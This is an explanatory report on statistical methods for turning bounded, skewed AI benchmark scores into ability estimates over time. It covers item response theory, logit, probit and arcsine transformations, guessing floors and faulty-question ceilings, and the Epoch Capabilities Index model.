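# Estimating AI capability over time from bounded and skewed benchmark scores

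## What benchmark scores and ability estimates are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators give to AI systems to compare them. (Developers usually call these systems "models", but this report uses that word for statistical models.) GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. Many numerical claims about the pace of AI progress are based on scores from tests like these. Tracking progress over several years requires using the scores to estimate the ability that produced them, which nobody can observe directly. This is difficult because a percentage score must fall between 0 and 100, while ability has no obvious upper or lower limit.

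### Scores, floors and ceilings

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes benchmark results as a table in which each row is a system, each column is a question, and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so a cell can also hold a fraction. A system's score is usually the average of its row, which is the share of the n questions it answered correctly. A system that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%.

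A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its creators could have written, so each score has some random error. The standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, it is 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.0 point at 95%. The error is smaller near 100%, but systems' scores also have less room to differ there.

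In practice the limits are often tighter than 0% and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that random guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, and that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. These practical limits are the benchmark's floor and ceiling. The floor is easy to work out for multiple choice, but the ceiling is harder because it depends on errors that may not have been found yet. The textbook chapter *Models*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a statistical search for bad questions in nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Some had a wrong answer key, and in others the grader failed to treat "$7.00" and "7" as the same answer.

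When a benchmark is new and hard, most systems score near the floor and a few score higher. Some years later, most score near the ceiling and a few weak or old systems score lower. In both cases the scores are skewed, bunching at one end and trailing off towards the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found both patterns in public benchmark scores, with systems clustered near the ceiling on easy benchmarks and near the floor on hard ones.

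A benchmark at the end of this process is "saturated". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top systems apart. For 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best systems with the random error expected in that gap. They first replaced the number of test items with its square root so that a few very large test sets would not dominate. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Some of the 29 have leaders tied at a low score, so not all of them are solved. Saturation is not always a bad sign, because the systems may have mastered the task. But a saturated benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress, because the best systems can keep improving while their scores hardly move.

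### The ability behind the scores

Schools met a version of this problem long before AI developers did, because pupils who sit different exam papers still need comparable marks. Item response theory, which dates from the 1950s, was the answer that testing experts arrived at. It gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates the two together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

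chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units, 95% at three and 98% at four. Equal steps in ability therefore add 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7, then 3. On this curve, a system that improves at a steady rate has scores that flatten near the ceiling, as benchmark scores do.

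The equation also implies that the ratio of two systems' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depends only on the difference in their abilities, not on the question's difficulty. Suppose two systems are one unit apart. On a question whose difficulty equals the weaker system's ability, they succeed 50% and 73% of the time; on a question two units harder, they succeed 12% and 27% of the time. In both cases, the stronger system's odds are about 2.7 times the weaker system's. If the model fits, an analyst can therefore compare two systems that never answered the same questions, provided that the questions' difficulties are known on a common scale.

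Ability in this sense is latent, meaning that it is a number the model assigns to a system to explain its answers, and nobody can measure it directly. Its zero is a convention, as with degrees Celsius, so a system with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1. The model also assumes that one number per system is enough. This is a simplification, since some systems are better at code and others at images, but it is more accurate than one might expect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked at groups of systems that had all taken the same benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for between 78% and 90% of the variation. Those groups were small, ranging from 42 systems on 4 benchmarks to 6 systems on 13, so I would treat the figures as encouraging but not settled.

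Systems can also be rated from wins and losses, which requires no answer key. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two systems' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a rating such that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that this is the Rasch equation with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty, and that the Elo ratings used in chess belong to the same family. These ratings have no fixed ceiling, but they reflect which reply people preferred, and people do not always prefer the correct one.

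### One gain on two scales

Suppose one system improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another improves from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large, at 10 percentage points compared with 5.

The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and on this scale the Rasch curve becomes a straight line. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 logits (from 0 to 0.405). Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75 logits (from 2.197 to 2.944), which is nearly twice as large. The second gain also removes a larger share of a system's errors, half of them rather than a fifth.

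Which gain is larger therefore depends on the scale, and we cannot determine the right scale from arithmetic alone. The comparison can also depend on the highest possible score. If 4% of the questions are faulty, so that the highest possible score is 96%, and the analyst rescales the results to treat 96% as full marks, the rise from 90% to 95% grows to 1.85 logits. The rise from 50% to 60% barely changes, at 0.43 logits.

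Real test data show the same distortion. *Raw Score Nonlinearity Obscures Growth* (Bezruczko, 2004) examined 25,000 records of Chicago preschool children whom teachers assessed on 65 skills in September and again in June. A 10-point gain in raw score corresponded to a gain of 0.7 to 4 logits, depending on the child's starting score.

### Order, interval and trend

People use benchmark scores to judge who is ahead (an order), by how much (an interval), and how fast the gap is changing (a trend). Each judgment needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

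On a single benchmark, any transformation that keeps higher scores higher, including the logit, leaves the ranking unchanged. With several benchmarks, the ranking by average score can depend on the scale. Suppose system A scores 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another, while system B scores 60% and 90%. B has the higher average in percentage points (75 against 72.5), but A has the higher average in logits (1.47 against 1.30). Such a reversal is ruled out only when one system leads on every benchmark.

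An interval scale requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal steps in ability. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) gives the example of school tests, where the difference between 15 and 20 must represent the same gain as the difference between 25 and 30. A count of right answers fails this condition when the questions differ in difficulty. Researchers have long disputed whether item response theory meets it. Applying any increasing function to the ability scale, and adjusting the assumed curve to compensate, produces a model that fits the answers equally well. Ballou cites a 1975 case in which the psychometrician Lord did this and saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

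An evaluator can put the same question to an AI system hundreds of times and observe how often it succeeds, whereas a child would remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes collecting these success rates for many systems and questions, then checking whether any single increasing curve converts every rate into the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. If no curve does, the claim that the ability scale has equal steps fails, though a consistent ranking may still be possible. Passing the check shows that the questions measure some quantity, but it could be memorisation instead of the intended skill. The check needs repeated answers to individual questions, so an analyst who has only published percentages must assume the spacing of the scale.

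Estimating a trend requires a scale that is correctly spaced at every date and keeps the same meaning over time. In education research, for example, Bond and Lang (*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, 2012) applied plausible order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two American surveys of children. The growth of the gap reversed in one survey and became much smaller in the other.

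The bounds on a score can make the gap between two developers' scores shrink even while the gap in their systems' ability grows. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 3 and both developers start at zero ability, but the leader's systems gain two units a year and the follower's gain one. The ability gap widens by one unit every year, while the score gap over the first six years is 15, 46, 45, 26, 12 and 5 points. Someone who looked only at scores from the third year on would conclude that the follower was catching up.

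Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They consider two developers whose effective computing power grows exponentially at different rates. The gap between the two eventually goes to zero on any measure that has an upper bound and rises smoothly with computing power. If the measure instead rises in line with the logarithm of computing power, as estimated ability seems to, the gap grows forever. Both kinds of measure can be fair descriptions. In their example, an engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours cares about its success rate over that stretch, which cannot exceed 100%. Another engineer wants the system to complete ever longer tasks, so for them the leader's advantage lasts.

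### Why benchmarks have to be joined

No single benchmark covers several years of progress. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, and its data on three mathematics benchmarks show that each has a narrow useful range. GSM8K has the easiest problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level.

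| System | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K distinguishes Llama 2 7B from GPT-4, but GPT-4 scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can barely measure further improvement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both score near zero on Mock AIME, while o3-mini scores much higher.

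The missing scores, marked by dashes, are typical too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 systems on 316 benchmarks, but these covered only 7.6% of the system-benchmark pairs. After they merged duplicates and dropped the systems and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 systems and 133 benchmarks remained, and still only 23.3% of the pairs had scores. The gaps also follow a pattern, because developers move on to harder tests as the old ones saturate. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but cautions that a developer may also omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy. Averaging the available scores would therefore penalise new systems for taking harder tests.

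The remedy is to estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, using systems with scores on two benchmarks to put both on one scale. Ho and colleagues do this in the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does it to adjust the prices of AI services for quality. Llama 2 7B and GPT-5 share no benchmark in the table above, but Llama 2 7B took GSM8K, GPT-5 took Mock AIME, and GPT-4 links them because it took both. GPT-4 is a poor link, though, because it scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on Mock AIME. Both scores are at the flat ends of the curve, where an error of a point or two in the score means a large error in estimated ability. A reliable link needs many systems in common, and some of them should score in the middle range of both tests.

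## Choosing a transformation for bounded and skewed scores

A transformation is an order-preserving function that an analyst applies to scores before fitting a model. Analysts usually do this so that a linear model is reasonable, which means that the transformed score should rise in a straight line with ability and the errors should be roughly normal (bell-shaped), with the same spread at every level of ability. The analyst must first decide where the scale really begins and ends, and how to handle scores at those limits. These decisions can change the results more than the choice of transformation does.

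### Finding the real floor and ceiling

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which fits item response models to individual questions, sets the guessing floor at 1/k for a question with k options and at 0 for a question that needs a free-form answer. Floors can differ widely within one benchmark. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available systems on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Eight of the tasks offer two options, which gives a floor of 50%, and another offers 19, which gives a floor of about 5%. A score of 52% is therefore barely better than guessing on the two-option tasks but much better than guessing on the 19-option task.

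Kearns starts from the standard item response curve with guessing:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty, a is the slope and c is the floor. Solving for a(θ − b) gives a logit corrected for guessing, where s is the observed score:

corrected logit = ln((s − c) / (1 − s))

With a floor of 25%, a rise from 30% to 40% equals 0.44 logits before the correction and 1.25 after it, while a rise from 90% to 95% equals 0.75 before and 0.77 after. The correction therefore matters most for weak systems, and so for the early years of a trend.

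It also creates a new difficulty. A system that guesses on 250 two-option questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so about half the time it will score below 50%, where the corrected logit does not exist. Systems that write out their answers can fall below the floor for another reason, because a refusal or an unreadable answer counts as wrong. (Kearns's data avoid this second problem, since the testing software takes whichever option letter the system considers most probable.)

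A ceiling d below 100% enters the formula in the same way, giving ln((s − c) / (d − s)), but finding d takes more work. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how people inspected every question in fifteen benchmarks that at least one of several systems got wrong. This method gives a lower bound on the number of faulty questions, because it misses any question on which every system agrees with a wrong answer key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for suspicious patterns in the answers of 114 systems on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled.

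Setting the ceiling at 100% minus the share of faulty questions can make it too low. On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that faulty questions outnumbered the errors reported for frontier systems. Those systems must have matched the answer key on some of the faulty questions, whether by luck, by memorisation, or because an ambiguous question still had a most likely answer. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and a system scores 97%, a ceiling of 95% would require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

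An analyst who has the answers to individual questions can remove the faulty questions and recompute the scores. If only percentages are available, it is better to try several ceilings, because results near the top are very sensitive to the choice. A score of 95% converts to 2.94 logits if the ceiling is 100%, 3.46 if it is 98%, and 4.55 if it is 96%.

### Scores of exactly 0% and 100%

The logit is minus infinity at 0% and infinity at 100%, so most analysts clip these scores, which means replacing them with nearby values. A small difference in the replacement value can make a large difference in logits. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a logit of 4.60, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.91. That difference of 2.31 is as large as the gap between scores of 50% and 91%.

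Published methods vary by at least this much. *The Price of Intelligence* moves its 89 scores of exactly 0% or 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points, so a perfect score becomes a logit of 6.91. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which builds a similar ability scale, clips scores at 0.5% and 99.5%, so a perfect score becomes 5.29. In food testing, *Interlaboratory Validation of a DNA Metabarcoding Assay for Mammalian and Poultry Species* assigned logits of −15 and +15 to samples with 0% and 100% of a species. A logit of 15 corresponds to a failure rate of about one in three million, too low for a benchmark of a few hundred questions to establish.

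The number of questions offers a better guide. The empirical logit adds half a question to both the right and the wrong answers:

ln((x + 0.5) / (n − x + 0.5))

where x is the number of right answers out of n. A perfect score is then worth 4.11 on a 30-question contest, 5.30 on 100 questions and 7.60 on 1,000. This is sensible, since a perfect score on a longer test is stronger evidence of high ability. By the same formula, 6.91 is about right for a perfect score on 500 questions and too generous for a shorter test.

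Some percentages are not counts of right answers, so they have no n. For these, Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, a paper on proportions in ecology, suggest adding a small constant to the numerator and denominator of the odds. They use the smallest non-zero proportion in the data or, where proportions are high, the smallest non-zero distance from 100%. Their comparisons suggested that the choice of constant might not affect the qualitative conclusions but could affect the estimated slopes, so they advise trying several values. This matters for AI trends because the slope is usually the main result.

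Analysts can avoid clipping by modeling the counts directly, for example with logistic regression. Under such a model, a system with a true success rate of 97% has about a 5% chance of answering 100 out of 100 questions correctly. The chance is 61% at a true rate of 99.5% and 90% at 99.9%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 97% but does little to distinguish 99.5% from 99.9%, and no infinite values arise. Ho and colleagues also leave the scores untransformed and fit an S-shaped curve bounded at 0% and 100%.

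### What each transformation does to the scale

The table compares the main candidates on the two gains from the earlier example, 50% to 60% and 90% to 95%. In the formulas, p is the score as a proportion, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, and N is the number of systems.

| Transformation | Formula | Second gain divided by first | Value at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | p | 0.50 | 1 |
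| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.84 | infinite |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.43 | infinite |
| Arcsine square root | arcsin(√p) | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| Logarithm | ln(100p + 1) | 0.30 | 4.62 |
| Box-Cox, λ = 3 | (p³ − 1)/3 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Yeo-Johnson, λ = 3 | ((1 + p)³ − 1)/3 | 0.77 | 2.33 |
| Quantile | Φ⁻¹(rank/(N + 1)) | depends on the other systems | depends on N |

The logit has the clearest justification, because it turns the Rasch curve into a straight line and its units are changes in the odds of success. But the Rasch curve describes single questions, and Kearns notes that applying it to a whole benchmark requires assuming that all the questions are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half of them have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2. As ability goes from 0 to 2 to 4, the expected score goes from 50% to 74% to 94%. The logit of the score rises by 1.05 in the first step and 1.69 in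 the second, so equal gains in ability no longer produce equal gains in the logit, even though every question follows the Rasch model exactly.

The probit assumes an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. Between about 10% and 90% it is almost identical to the logit, apart from a change of units, but it stretches the extremes less. Clipping therefore causes less distortion. On the probit scale, the gap between 99% and 99.9% equals the gap between 50% and 78%, compared with 50% and 91% on the logit scale. The probit's units are harder to interpret than odds, and it is still infinite at 0% and 100%.

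Biologists long preferred the arcsine square root transformation. It is finite at both ends of the scale, so it needs no clipping, and it makes the random error in a score about equal at every level. But the transformed scale is still bounded, so a steadily improving system's scores must eventually flatten out. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* points out that a bounded scale also conflicts with models that assume normally distributed true values, since a normal distribution has no limits.

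Extrapolation makes the problem worse. Warton and Hui fitted a straight line to arcsine-transformed data on the percentage of leaf area plants lose while their leaves expand. Losses increased with expansion time, yet converting the line back to percentages gave the same prediction, 0.42%, for 5.35 days as for 19 days. This happened because the line extended beyond the range of the arcsine scale, where the sine function reverses direction and repeats its values. A forecast of benchmark scores could fail in the same way at the upper end, but not if it used the logit, because each logit value corresponds to exactly one percentage.

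A variant called the Freeman-Tukey double arcsine adds two arcsine terms:

arcsin(√(x/(n + 1))) + arcsin(√((x + 1)/(n + 1)))

Because n appears in the formula separately from the score, the transformation can reverse the order of two scores from tests of different lengths. For example, 0 out of 30 becomes 0.18, while 5 out of 1,000 becomes 0.15. *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* (2022) advises against using the double arcsine to combine studies because of this kind of paradoxical behaviour, and recommends the ordinary arcsine or a model of the counts instead. Some statisticians still defend it for medical data, but an analyst comparing systems across benchmarks of very different lengths has good reason to avoid it.

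The logarithm stretches low scores and compresses high ones. It can help with a new, hard benchmark where most systems score near zero and a few score much higher. On an old benchmark it makes the ceiling problem worse, as the ratio of 0.30 in the table indicates.

Box-Cox and Yeo-Johnson are families of curves, with a parameter λ that sets the amount of bending. The Box-Cox formula is (xᵠ − 1)/λ with the exponent φ equal to λ, and it becomes ln(x) when λ is zero. It works only for positive values. Yeo-Johnson extends the idea to negative values:

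- for x ≥ 0, ((1 + x)^λ − 1)/λ, or ln(1 + x) when λ = 0
- for x < 0, −((1 − x)^(2 − λ) − 1)/(2 − λ), or −ln(1 − x) when λ = 2

In both families, λ = 1 does not change the shape of the data, values below 1 pull in a long right tail, and values above 1 correct a long left tail. Since benchmark scores are never negative, Yeo-Johnson is equivalent to Box-Cox applied to 1 + x, and its ability to handle negative values is of little use here. Neither family removes the upper limit, because for any λ a score of 100% becomes a finite number that no system can exceed.

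Software usually chooses the λ that makes the transformed data look most normal, and a few outliers can distort that choice. *Transforming variables to central normality* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2020) gives the example of fuel economy in 297 cars. Most of the values were already close to normal, but three plug-in cars had far higher figures. The standard method chose λ = −0.11, close to a logarithm, which brought the three cars closer to the others but made the rest of the data skewed. On a new benchmark, the outlier may be the first system to make real progress, and the fitted transformation would shrink the lead that the analyst wants to measure. The paper proposes an estimator that gives outliers no weight when choosing λ, but it still aims to make the rest of the data normal.

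### Normal errors, not normal scores

A linear Gaussian model of benchmark scores has the form

transformed score = a(θ − b) + error

and the word "Gaussian" refers to the error. Given a system's ability, the scores it might have obtained should follow a normal distribution around the line. The model makes no such demand on the spread of scores across systems. If an evaluator tests forty small systems and five large ones, the scores will be skewed even when the model is exactly right.

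Testing the scores themselves for normality is a common mistake, because the test mixes the errors with the differences between the systems under study. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), for example, chose the double arcsine partly because a normality test on the transformed accuracies favoured it over the logit, the logarithm and the ordinary arcsine.

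AI systems are an especially poor basis for this kind of test because those with published scores are not a representative sample of any population. Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that they form a stable population: developers may release only the systems that did well in internal tests, the field changes quickly, and a system's size strongly affects most of its scores. A skewed distribution may simply reflect which systems people chose to test.

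The quantile transformation builds that decision into the scale. It ranks the systems and spaces them as if their abilities followed a normal distribution. Suppose five systems score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Their transformed values are −0.97, −0.43, 0, 0.43 and 0.97, so the steps from 40% to 50% and from 70% to 80% are both 0.54. If five weaker systems are added to the leaderboard, the first step shrinks to 0.23 and the second to 0.43. The second is now almost twice the first, although none of the original five systems has changed. In logits the two steps are 0.41 and 0.54, regardless of which other systems are on the leaderboard.

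Estimating λ from the data has a milder form of the same fault, because the best λ changes as systems join or leave the sample. Some time-series models learn the whole transformation from the data.

The spread of abilities does matter in one case, when an analyst treats abilities as draws from a normal population, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* does by placing a normal prior on them. This assumption has little influence when each system has plenty of scores. That paper has a median of 17 benchmark results per system, and the typical uncertainty in an ability estimate is 0.12, on a scale where the spread between the systems it prices is 1. The prior would matter more for a system with two or three scores.

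### How a transformation changes the errors

The errors should also be about equally large at every level of ability. Warton and Hui consider this more important than normality, because linear models work fairly well with non-normal errors but are sensitive to errors of unequal size. Transforming a score to remove its bound can make the errors more unequal.

For independent questions, squaring the standard error given earlier gives the variance of a score, p(1 − p)/n. To find the variance after a smooth transformation, one multiplies by the square of the transformation's slope (statisticians call this the delta method). The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1 − p)), so

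variance of the logit ≈ [1/(p(1 − p))]² × p(1 − p)/n = 1/(n p(1 − p))

With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.20 logits at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. Errors are therefore largest near 0% or 100% on the logit scale, whereas on the raw scale they are largest near 50%.

For the arcsine square root, the slope is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), and the same calculation gives a variance of 1/(4n). This variance does not depend on the score, so the error is the same at every level, which is the main argument for the arcsine. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a reply to Warton and Hui, objects that the logit exaggerates differences in variance instead of removing them. The formula above supports this objection, although some medical guides, including *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, list the logit among the transformations that stabilise variance.

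The arcsine helps less in practice than in theory. The approximation works poorly near 0% and 100%, and the transformation equalises errors only between tests of the same length. The physics benchmark CritPt has 70 questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, has 2,500, so their arcsine errors differ by a factor of six.

Sampling error is also only part of the total. Prompts, testing software and a system's particular strengths all move its scores away from the line. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that a change of testing software can shift a score by more than 5. If σ² is the variance from all these other sources in logits, the total is approximately

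σ² + 1/(n p(1 − p))

*The Price of Intelligence* estimates a single error standard deviation of 0.449 logits for all benchmarks, but sampling error in logits grows as scores approach 100%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, the sampling error at a score of 50% is 0.14 logits, which accounts for about a tenth of the model's error variance. At 95% it is 0.33 and accounts for roughly half. At 99% it is 0.71, which is more than the model's total error. The paper acknowledges that, with a single error, its model treats scores as equally informative at every level of ability and cannot by itself detect saturation.

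Its author tried two more flexible models, and both failed. The first used a beta distribution, which suits proportions because it stays between 0 and 1. But on 86% of the benchmarks the scores fell on a coarse grid, with several systems tied at the same value, and narrowing the distribution around those values could improve the fit without limit. The second gave each benchmark its own error variance. On a benchmark with very few scores (the smallest had five), the model could fit them perfectly and push the variance to zero.

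*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives each benchmark its own variance and uses a prior that makes values near zero improbable, which prevents the variance from collapsing. An analyst could instead keep a common σ and add the sampling term for each score, but should then calculate p from the fitted line rather than the observed score. Otherwise a perfect score would have infinite variance and therefore no weight in the fit.

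Plotting the residuals (the differences between observed and fitted values) against the fitted values shows most remaining problems. A fan shape means the spread of the errors varies, and a bend means the curve has the wrong shape. If the strongest systems all fall below the zero line on one benchmark, its ceiling is probably under 100%. If the weakest systems all lie above the line, the assumed guessing floor is probably too low.

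In Warton and Hui's leaf data, the raw percentages produced a clear funnel, the arcsine reduced it, and the logit removed it. This does not contradict the variance formula, which applies to counts of successes, because the leaf losses were measurements of area. Which transformation equalises the errors depends on their source. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, differences in testing conditions are likely to dominate, and the logit may do well. On a 30-question contest, the sampling error at a score of 50% is 9 percentage points, which is too large to leave out.

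### Comparing transformations on real scores

Kearns fitted the same five-factor model to the BIG-Bench Hard scores with and without the guess-corrected logit. With the logit, a standard measure of misfit fell from 0.088 to 0.062, where lower is better and 0.06 counts as excellent. Several other measures of fit also improved. Kearns could not compare likelihoods directly because software limits required transforming the data instead of building the curve into the model.

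The transformation also changed the apparent structure of ability. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. After the transformation, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Some of the evidence for a single general ability may therefore come from the choice of scale.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos made the broadest comparison, using the 2,604 scores in their filtered collection of 84 systems and 133 benchmarks. They combined seven transformations with twelve methods of predicting missing scores. In each trial they hid half of a system's known scores, predicted them from the remaining data, and converted the predictions back to the original scale. They repeated this with different random splits, producing about 20,000 test predictions for each combination.

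The table gives the median error, as a percentage of the true score, for two methods. The first gives each system and each benchmark an overall level and adds a correction based on two factors. The second uses only two factors. "Quantile" means plain ranks, without the conversion to a normal distribution, and "arcsinh" is the inverse hyperbolic sine of the score divided by 50, a curve similar to the logarithm.

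| Transformation | Levels plus two factors | Two factors alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 7.77% | 8.49% |
| Probit | 7.80% | 8.53% |
| Quantile | 8.00% | 8.42% |
| None | 8.25% | 8.89% |
| Arcsinh | 8.84% | 9.55% |
| Square root | 8.95% | 9.57% |
| Logarithm | 9.68% | 10.53% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos adopted the combination of the logit and the first method, which had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. In August 2026 they repeated the test on a larger set of 129 systems and 253 benchmarks. Measured in percentage points, the same combination had the lowest error, at 4.43, followed by the probit at 4.47.

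The transformations that stretch only the low end did worse than no transformation at all, which is good evidence against using the logarithm for a mixed collection of benchmarks. The differences at the top of the table are much smaller. The logit reduced error by only about 6% compared with raw scores and was practically tied with the probit. With a third method, which averages the scores of similar systems, raw scores did slightly better than the logit (9.33% error against 9.40%).

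Accurate prediction also does not establish that a scale has equal steps. Ranks predicted almost as well as logits, even though they discard the distances between scores. An analyst who only wants to fill in missing results could reasonably use any of the top three transformations, but this test is of little use for judging whether progress is speeding up.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos left three sets of ratings untransformed because they are not percentages and have no floor or ceiling to correct: Chatbot Arena ratings, Codeforces programming ratings and the Elo-type ratings for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Another reason to leave Bradley-Terry ratings untransformed is that the difference between two ratings is already proportional to the logit of the expected win rate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did rescale each set to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that ratings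 in the thousands could be used alongside logits. Rescaling does not make the relationship between the two scales linear, so an analyst who combines them should plot one against the other to check whether it is.

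## Estimating ability and benchmark difficulty together

An analyst can fit the raw scores with a curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%, instead of transforming them until a straight line fits. The same fit estimates every system's ability and every benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues built such a model, and Epoch AI uses a revised version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### The Rosetta Stone model

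Each system has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch curve with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues started from the simpler idea that scores rise in a straight line with ability, but stay at 0% when the benchmark is too hard and at 100% when it is too easy. They chose a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, because they expected scores to level off gradually at both ends.

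The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability near a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As a system's ability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating two closely matched systems, but it is useful over a narrower range. Expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

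Ho and colleagues took some of their scores from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and the rest from outside sources, which often do not. If a system had scores from several setups on one benchmark, they kept the highest, which slightly favours systems that people tested more often. They dropped systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 systems, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark.

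The fit minimises the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation with strength 0.1). Without the penalty, the best estimate of ability for a system with perfect scores on every benchmark it took would be infinite, because the curve never quite reaches 100%.

On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 at high effort 2.51 and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65. The fitted curves account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern that a single ability score per system cannot capture. For example, Claude systems do better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well systems can work out where a photograph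 was taken.

The equation also has no guessing floor and no ceiling below 100%, although real benchmarks have both.

### Fixing the origin and the unit

Two kinds of change to the parameters leave every expected score the same. An analyst can add the same number to every ability and difficulty, because only the differences between them enter the equation, or double every slope while halving every ability and difficulty. For example, a system of ability 3 on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2 has an expected score of 88%, and so does a system of ability 1.5 on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 4. The scores therefore cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

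Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande as an anchor benchmark, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. WinoGrande tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. Each question has two options, so a system with an ability of zero has a predicted raw score of 50%, the same as guessing. This does not affect comparisons between systems, because the zero point is arbitrary.

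The distribution of abilities in the sample can also define the scale. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the mean ability of 4,272 systems to 0 and the variance to 1. One unit is then one standard deviation in that sample, about 98% of which is community-made variants of a few developers' systems. Adding a few hundred weak systems would change every ability estimate. The ECI avoids this by fixing two well-known systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

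With plain least squares, changing the anchor benchmark would only change the scale's zero point and unit, not the fit. But Ho and colleagues tried different anchors and found small changes in the estimates. The penalty is a likely cause, because it shrinks large parameter values, and the choice of unit affects which values are large.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so an old system's value can shift slightly even if its own scores are unchanged.

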